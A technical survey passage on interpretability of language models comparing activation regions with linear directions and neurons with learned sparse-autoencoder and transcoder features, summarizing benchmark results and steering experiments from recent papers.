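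where μ_k is the center of the region, the columns of W_k are its local directions, z says how far to move along each of them, and ε is leftover noise. The method assumes that z and ε follow bell curves. Each region is then a Gaussian cloud with covariance

C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ contains the variance of the noise in each coordinate.

Shafran and colleagues trained each mixture on 100 million activation vectors, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region. An ordinary clustering algorithm supplied the starting centers. Training then used no labels and adjusted the centers, directions, noise and each region's overall share π_k to make the observed vectors as probable as possible.

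To assign a vector to a region, the method uses Bayes' theorem:

R_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x; μ_j, C_j)

Here N is the density of the Gaussian cloud at x, and R_k(x) is the probability that x belongs to region k.

The most probable region for a vector is not always the one with the nearest center. Suppose two regions are equally common, and the noise has a variance of 1 in each coordinate. The first region has its center at (0, 0) and the local direction (2, 0), which stretches it horizontally. The second has its center at (6, 0) and the local direction (0, 2), which stretches it vertically. The vector (4, 0) is closer to the second center, but it is 1.8 standard deviations from the first and 2 from the second, so the first region has a probability of 60%. The best estimate of z in the first region is 1.6, which reconstructs the vector as (3.2, 0), with the remaining 0.8 attributed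 to noise.

Rotating the individual local directions within their subspace leaves C_k unchanged, so only the center and the subspace as a whole are meaningful.

Many regions are easy to recognize. One region in Llama covers film and television genres. Moving activations toward its center made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. Within it, one local direction promoted "fantasy" and "RPG", and another promoted "detective" and "spy". A narrower region contains uses of the word "National", with local directions for sports leagues and for committees. But a concept often extends over several regions. For instance, happiness and surprise have separate regions in a neighborhood of emotions. Of 670 regions the team checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors.

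These regions are statistical clusters, unlike the polytopes of a ReLU network. A polytope's boundary is where the network's formula changes, and the weights determine it exactly. A cluster's boundary is where another cluster becomes more probable, and it depends on the training text, the number of regions and the starting centers. The model need not apply a single affine map inside a cluster, and its computation need not change when an activation leaves the cluster. An activation unlike any in the training text is still assigned to a region, even if none fits it.

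### Where regions win and lose

The team tested its mixtures on the part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that measures how well a method finds a given variable. Three tasks concern the continent, country and language of a place, and the fourth, MCQA, concerns the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. The scores are accuracies after intervening on the variable.

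| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
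| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most across the whole layer. DBM learns from examples which of a method's components to use. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also learns from examples, and it looks for one linear subspace for the whole layer that contains a given variable. The mixture beat the SAEs on all eight tasks and DBM on five. DAS beat the mixture on six tasks, including Llama's multiple-choice task, where it led by more than 20 points.

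The comparison with SAEs somewhat favors the mixture because the team trained small mixtures on the benchmark's own prompts, while the SAEs were large and general-purpose. The team used DBM to select the mixture's components, so its scores include some supervision, as the SAEs' scores do.

On Gemma, using the centers alone gave nearly the same scores on the three tasks about places as using the centers and local directions together. But a single factor analyzer, which treats the whole layer as one region, also matched the mixture on these tasks, so they don't require several regions. On the multiple-choice task, a single factor analyzer reached only about 35% in either model. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that the task needs local structure. But the single analyzer may have had too few directions, since they limited it to at most 50. On the same task, PCA, which is also a global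 method, came within three points of the mixture on Gemma and beat it on Llama.

For steering, the team moved activations toward a region's center instead of adding a vector:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k

A language model then judged whether the resulting text was fluent and matched the description of the region. On Gemma, the regions' median score was about twice that of SAE features, and on Llama it was about a third higher, except in the earlier layer. Regions also usually scored higher than directions calculated from the difference between two averages, but lower than ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from examples, and lower than telling the model what to talk about. The regions' text was slightly less fluent, and increasing the number of regions didn't consistently help. The methods also steered toward different concepts with different descriptions, so part of the gap may reflect which concepts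 were easier to steer toward.

One result suggests that a center is a location rather than a direction. In a test on Gemma, moving the activations toward the center scored 0.24, while adding the center's vector to them scored 0.12. For SAE features, adding the feature's vector worked slightly better than moving toward the feature.

### One vector for four tasks

In November 2026, Hewitt went further and argued that researchers should not rely on either of Olah's two conditions. In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single steering vector v and four strengths. Adding v at each strength made a common language model perform a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment. If a vector's length showed only a feature's intensity, the four strengths should have produced different amounts of the same behavior.

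In the second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task. If composition worked by addition, the sum should have combined the first two tasks.

A few ReLU neurons are enough to produce both effects. Let s be the strength of a vector, and consider

ReLU(s − 1) − 2·ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

This is 1 at strength 2, and 0 at strengths 1, 3 and 4. Other neurons could respond only at the other strengths. For the second effect, add a third neuron to the two-neuron network that computes |x1 − x2|:

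| Input | ReLU(x1 − x2) | ReLU(x2 − x1) | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If each neuron triggers its own task, the sum of the first two inputs triggers only the third task. These examples show only that the effects are possible, but Hewitt's experiments found them in ordinary language models with common steering tasks.

The experiments refute the idea that an activation's direction alone determines what it represents in the model. Its strength and whatever else is present also matter. Black and colleagues had already found that lengthening an activation vector could change a model's answer from cougar to cheetah, but the two animals are similar, and nobody had chosen them in advance.

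Conversely, many different steering vectors can produce indistinguishable behavior, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For example, adding a component that later layers ignore changes the vector but not the behavior. Researchers therefore can't recover a unique direction from a model's behavior, or always predict the behavior from the direction alone.

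One objection is that gradient descent can find strange vectors that the model never produces on its own. The parasite features of Sutter and colleagues are a reason for caution about such searches. Hewitt anticipates the objection but sees no reason to regard SAE features or differences between averages as more natural than these vectors. Anyone who disagrees would need to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that this might be possible.

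The normal range of activations could supply part of a definition. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* describes the common criticism that steering by adding a vector can greatly change an activation's length and push it outside that range. Researchers could check whether Hewitt's effects persist when all steered activations stay within the normal range. If they don't, addition and scaling could still describe well how models process ordinary text, as the weekday results suggest. But someone who uses directions to control a model or detect misbehavior would still have to worry, because an intervention or an attacker can push activations outside the range.

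Despite these results, language models still have much useful linear structure. Hewitt agrees that steering by addition and linear probes work well, and that some directions may be truly linear. In a recent example, GPT-6 Astra improved a small model's mathematics by editing its weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Zhi Wang and three colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit improves the model by pushing activations along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation. Training the part that sets the strength improved the model further.

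### Regions and directions by each criterion

Regions give short descriptions of single activations. With 32,000 regions, naming one takes 15 bits, and ten local coordinates at 7 bits each take another 70, for a total of 85. An SAE with 65,536 entries, the size that Shafran and colleagues used for Gemma, takes 23 bits for each active entry, or 92 for four. But the mixture's dictionary is much longer. Each region has a center and ten directions, which makes 352,000 vectors, over five times as many as the SAE has. The bits needed to correct reconstruction errors don't clearly favor either method. The paper reports lower reconstruction error for the SAEs everywhere, but in its figures the largest mixture had lower error in two of the four layers.

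A model needs many regions to represent combinations of independent features. With a separate region for each combination of seven days and 24 hours, it would need 168 centers. If it adds a vector for the day to a vector for the hour, it needs only 31 vectors. Llama seems to do something close to this, since its main axis for clock time was nearly perpendicular (88 degrees) to the plane of the weekdays. Directions should therefore give the shorter account where features combine freely.

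Regions predict the effects of interventions better than the directions that SAEs find without labels, but usually worse than methods that learn a direction or linear subspace from labeled examples. Either good global directions exist and SAEs often miss them, or the labels give those methods an advantage that regions would also benefit from. Giving regions the same supervision would help to distinguish these explanations. Hewitt's results are evidence against predicting from direction alone, but they don't show that regions would have predicted the results on the four tasks.

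Neither framework is very stable across contexts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering vectors worked on average for all seven prompt types tested, but that their effects varied widely between samples and were often the opposite of those intended. Vectors for the same behavior also pointed in different directions when they came from different prompts. Regions change with the number of clusters, and in Gemma, more clusters made most regions narrower and more specific to single words.

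The weekday results slightly favor directions. In ordinary web text, the activations for a single day were scattered over 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighboring days were 0.90 times the radius apart, so a fixed region for Monday in that plane would overlap with its neighbors. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted what each context added to all seven days, the scatter fell to 0.23, which means the differences between days were more stable than their positions.

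The right level of detail depends on the behavior, as proportionality would suggest. For a place's continent in Gemma, the center of a region is enough, and its local coordinates make no difference. The multiple-choice task also requires the local directions, because accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without them. The effect of Hewitt's vector changes with its strength, so describing it as a direction without stating a range is too coarse.

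### Directions that hold within regions

These results make a combined view attractive, in which a direction's effect is stable within a region but may differ elsewhere. A mixture of factor analyzers is one way to formalize this view. But it places each region at a fixed point in the whole activation space, so it is poorly suited to features that combine freely.

*How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes an alternative in which an activation is a sum of points from several nearly perpendicular shapes, only some of which are rays. One shape could be the arrangement of weekdays and another a straight line for formality. Each shape could have its own regions, and the model would still combine the shapes by addition. This fits the weekday results better than fixed regions do, because a change of context can shift all seven days without disturbing their arrangement. It also partly answers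 the problem of ducks on sunny days, which Sharkey could not solve for polytopes, because the duck and the weather would belong to different shapes.

A view that combines local regions with global directions can be made to fit any result. Whenever a direction's effect changes, someone can draw a new boundary there and say that the activation has entered another region. The view is testable only if researchers fix the regions before they see the effects of an intervention.

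Hewitt's vector would make a good test of the combined view. Researchers could take an existing mixture, add the vector at its four strengths, and record which region each steered activation falls in. The combined view predicts that the four tasks correspond to different regions. If all four fell in one region, the behavior would be changing without crossing a boundary, which would be strong evidence against the view, at least for those regions. Finding that a direction's effect changes as often within regions as between them would also be strong evidence against it.

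The view would also lose its point if a global set of directions of the same total size kept matching the mixture on new tasks, because the regions would then make the description longer without improving predictions. A single factor analyzer matched the mixture on the tasks about places, and PCA did about as well on multiple choice. The account would turn into a lookup table if predictions kept improving only because researchers added more and smaller regions, until each covered a handful of activations.

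## Neurons against learned features as the basic unit

Anyone who explains a network by directions in its activation space has to choose among infinitely many. Neurons come with the network, while learned features come from a second model that researchers have to train, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For several years most researchers preferred learned features, but in 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

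### Why researchers left neurons

A language model's neurons are in its MLPs, the layers that alternate with attention. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap list three observations that turned researchers away from neurons as the basic unit. First, a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. Second, representations seem to change from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers might not share a vocabulary. Third, some tasks, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons at once.

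Early measurements were discouraging too. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recalls two from 2023. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

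Features scored better on such ratings, but they leave an error that the full set of neurons doesn't. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That estimate was for one SAE in one layer, and tracing a circuit through features requires SAEs in several layers. In a reply, Neel Nanda agreed with the point but noted that loss is hard to convert into compute accurately.

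### What changes when researchers retrain the dictionary

If SAE features were a network's natural units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart in the other SAE. The SAEs shared 30% of their features in a dictionary of about 131,000 for one layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a dictionary of about 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. After nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the others.

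Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words, often in languages other than English. Someone who trained only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt the citation feature.

How much SAEs disagree depends on how they are trained. Longer training increased their overlap, and SAEs with the older ReLU design agreed more than those with the newer TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. SAEs with larger dictionaries agreed less, so training bigger SAEs doesn't seem to make them converge.

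Dictionary size also changes the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares dictionaries of different sizes by moving features from one to another. Some features of a larger SAE are new, while others resemble features that the smaller one already has. The paper also trains a second SAE on the directions of the first, which can break them down into further interpretable parts. It concludes that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and recommends trying several sizes for each task.

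*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defense of SAEs. The team trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than the figures of Paulo and Belrose, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only writing directions and used a smaller dictionary. Removing the features that reappeared almost every time damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many features that almost never reappeared. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and parts of words.

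The unstable features also lay in a similar subspace across runs, so researchers have reason to trust the stable features individually but the unstable ones only as a group.

Good scores also don't show that a feature reflects anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the randomized models. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used it to judge which words in other texts activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scores on this task were similar for the trained and random networks. They fell to near chance only in a control where a word had a different random vector each time it appeared.

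A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and an SAE can find that information. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different words activated each feature. Features in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those in the random models continued to respond to one word or a few. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against SAEs, and neurons need the same comparison with random networks.

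### Circuits built from neurons

Some earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than they are. An MLP computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. Work on circuits had often used the coordinates of that output vector as the "neurons" to compare with SAE features. But no activation function acts on those coordinates separately, so there is no special reason to treat them as units.

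In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the activations instead. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked each unit by its estimated influence on the model's preference for the right verb, kept the highest-ranked units, and set the rest to their averages. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of output coordinates.

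Neuron circuits still had to be slightly larger than SAE circuits until the team switched to RelP to estimate each unit's influence. RelP works backward from the answer, holding each nonlinear step at its value on the current input. With RelP, neurons did as well as SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb. A circuit of about 200 was almost perfectly faithful, and removing it almost eliminated the behavior. The SAE circuits were also allowed to include their reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret.

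The team then asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The team found 257 influential neurons and selected by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that Anthropic researchers had found with learned features in another model. Changing a group's activations altered the model's answer in five of the six cases. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

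This is good evidence that you can find a circuit without learned features. It doesn't show that neuron circuits are easy to interpret, since a person chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons to explain the circuit. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret without some way of grouping them.

### How many jobs a neuron has

In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u:

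a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative, so g acts as a gate on u, which is multiplied by SiLU(g) to give the neuron's activation. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, and the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. Because a neuron can have a large positive or a large negative activation, researchers now often count the two as separate units, which Cammarata calls poles.

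In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to have several functions developed them by extending what they already responded to. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last of these look unrelated to someone who hasn't seen the "diy" step.

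A plausible story connecting a neuron's meanings isn't enough, because it is easy to invent a connection between almost any two things afterward. Watching the neuron acquire those meanings during training, in the order given in the story, is better evidence, and Cammarata reports doing this. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier where the best-known polysemantic neurons were found, with a more modern architecture but the same size and data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version.

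Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each word to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. They first set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero at every step. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of the influence comes from strong activations.

They next looked at cases where each neuron was strongly active. For each case, they traced which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the neuron's output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. An exception was a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

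Their analysis of modes includes random directions as a baseline, which applies to neurons the control that Heap and colleagues recommend for SAEs. If a random direction also had one tidy mode, the tidiness would come from the tracing method or the text and would not be a reason to prefer neurons.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

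- **Detection.** A model that had only the description could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because it rarely mentions anything close to the neuron's subject.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations word by word. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage that removing the neuron had caused, as a share of the most that any repair could achieve.
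- **Writing new text.** The agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most demanding of these because a description has to be accurate enough to perform part of the neuron's function. But the test covers only strong activations, where neurons are easiest to describe.

### Learned features that copy neurons

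Some learned features turn out to be neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for "neuron features" in 13 public transcoders, which imitate an MLP with sparse features. A neuron feature's reading and writing directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6 to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but 58 to 83% of all feature activations.

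Neuron features were also the most trustworthy part of the dictionary. When the pair retrained transcoders from new starting points, neuron features usually made up more than half of the features that reappeared. In a dictionary with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, close to the 20,480 poles in the layer it imitated.

They also compared Jacobians, which describe how small changes to the input affect the output. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder's Jacobian scored about 0.3 against the MLP's. The neuron features alone scored about the same, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Olah's toy transcoder failed in the same way.

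One experiment complicates the conclusion that training discovers neurons. Starting a transcoder's reading directions at the neurons raised the share that ended up resembling a neuron from 11% to 92%, with little loss in reconstruction quality. In one type of transcoder, many of the other features also stayed near their random starting points. Very different dictionaries can evidently meet the training goal, so researchers can't assume that the one training finds is the only good one.

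Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that features do some things better than neurons. They collected 1,500 common two-word phrases and looked for a unit that responds to each. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features at their strongest activations, but harder to interpret over the full range. When a model translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active, and the transcoder combined them into a clean feature for red.

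An account in terms of neurons is also inexact if it keeps only a few of them. Keeping only the strongest 50 or so in each layer made Gemma 3 4B's predictions much worse, and the researchers had to train a linear correction to repair this. With the correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with a transcoder, although the layer's output was less accurate than the transcoder's. A short account in terms of neurons can therefore need training too, though much less than a dictionary of learned features does.

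### Reading a unit by its causes or by its effects

Most descriptions of neurons and features summarize the texts that activate them. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way. Such descriptions can miss what a neuron does. Arora and colleagues found a neuron whose description was roughly "the word *is* in statements about state capitals". Weakening or strengthening it could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. The description doesn't mention that the neuron makes the model say a capital.

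Shone and Dunlap describe another neuron in the same model that is strongly active both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on an unrelated question about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but its effects show a single function, adding "John".

A simplified version shows that both verdicts can be correct. Let p be 1 when the text is about the password cracker and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 when it is about the Gospel and 0 otherwise. The neuron computes ReLU(p + q) and adds a vector for "John" multiplied by the result. A dictionary could replace the neuron with two features, ReLU(p) and ReLU(q), that each add the same vector multiplied by their own value. Since p and q are never negative, the neuron and the pair of features give the same output on every input.

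Which account is better depends on what someone wants to predict. The neuron account predicts that removing this one neuron weakens both answers. Someone who wants to remove the fact about the Gospel without affecting the password cracker needs the feature account, which represents them separately.

To measure how common such cases are, Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in a 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The lens estimates how a small change in the residual stream affects the model's later choice of words. Researchers average the Jacobian from layer ℓ to the final layer over many prompts and positions to get a matrix J. If W_U is the matrix that turns the final layer into scores for words, a neuron that adds the vector w gets the scores

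W_U J w

and the highest-scoring words indicate what the neuron contributes. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

That number addresses a narrower question than whether neurons are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a neuron's output vector mixes concepts. Each neuron has only one such vector, so its direct contribution can vary between contexts only in strength and sign. A feature also writes along one fixed direction, so interpreting features by their effects would probably make many of them look simpler too.

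*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens describes everything in single tokens, although many concepts take several, and that its results are noisy in early layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. Averaging over prompts could also hide cases where later layers use a neuron's output differently in different contexts. Tigges and colleagues' modes are a useful complement because they trace causes and effects separately in each context.

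Shone and Dunlap also answer the other two objections to neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons that are each interpretable.

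A companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. The neurons were chosen by both their causes and their effects, without extra training. They generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that researchers had modified.

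### Larger models and less ordinary text

The 2.9% figure from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. Within each family of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

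| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons kept | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270M) | 37.9% | 14,000 |
| Largest (27B) | 21.5% | 286,000 |

Whether large models are "sparse" therefore depends on whether one counts the share of active neurons or their number. The share shows how selectively a model uses its neurons. The number matters more to a person who wants to follow what the model did on one word, because 286,000 neurons are too many for anyone to read. A dictionary might also need more active features in a larger model to keep the loss equally low, so the high neuron count isn't by itself an argument for features.

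The study also qualifies the original result, for which Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the necessary share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the words. Sorting the same words with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not tested this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the word.

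testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that results like these depend on the text researchers use. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behavior, so a good description should also work on unusual inputs. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, the instructions that developers give a model, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

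The passages that agents wrote to activate neurons partly answer this objection, since they went beyond anything in a large collection of text. But the agents started from the descriptions, so they could find only what the descriptions led them to expect. The objection applies more directly to features, because the text researchers choose determines which features an SAE learns. For a neuron, that choice affects only the description.

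### Which criteria favor which unit

Neurons are the better unit for an exact account, as long as all of them are kept. For short accounts, the better unit depends on what the account has to reproduce. Naming 64 active units takes about 920 bits for the Gemma 3 4B layer with 20,480 neuron poles and 1,150 bits for a transcoder with 262,144 features, and the neurons need no separate dictionary. The bits needed for corrections could reverse this advantage. Neurons need more correction than features if the account has to reproduce the layer's output, but less if it only has to reproduce the model's predictions.

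When the network is held fixed, neurons seem decisively more reproducible than SAE features, because retraining an SAE changes its features but not the network's neurons. Hu and colleagues, however, recommend looking for what stays the same across training runs of the network itself, and a new run could produce different neurons. A fair test would retrain the network and measure whether its neurons or its stable features change more.

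Neurons do slightly better on faithfulness and prediction under intervention, because they match features on circuit size and account for most of the transcoders' agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. Features do better on coverage of specific concepts, especially phrases and weak activations. Proportionality can favor either, depending on the question. The description "John" has the right level of detail for someone who asks what a neuron adds, but is too coarse for someone who asks why the model gave a particular answer about the Gospel.

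The best unit may also differ between parts of a network. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that well-trained models without spare capacity pack extra concepts into the residual stream but not into their MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression more and overlapping concepts everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also notes that when VPD split a model's weights into parts, it found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons.

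If this is right, neurons are natural units for the MLPs, but they can't describe the residual stream, which has no neurons. Researchers who want to explain what the residual stream carries between layers have to find directions in it, whether from the vectors that neurons write or from a dictionary.
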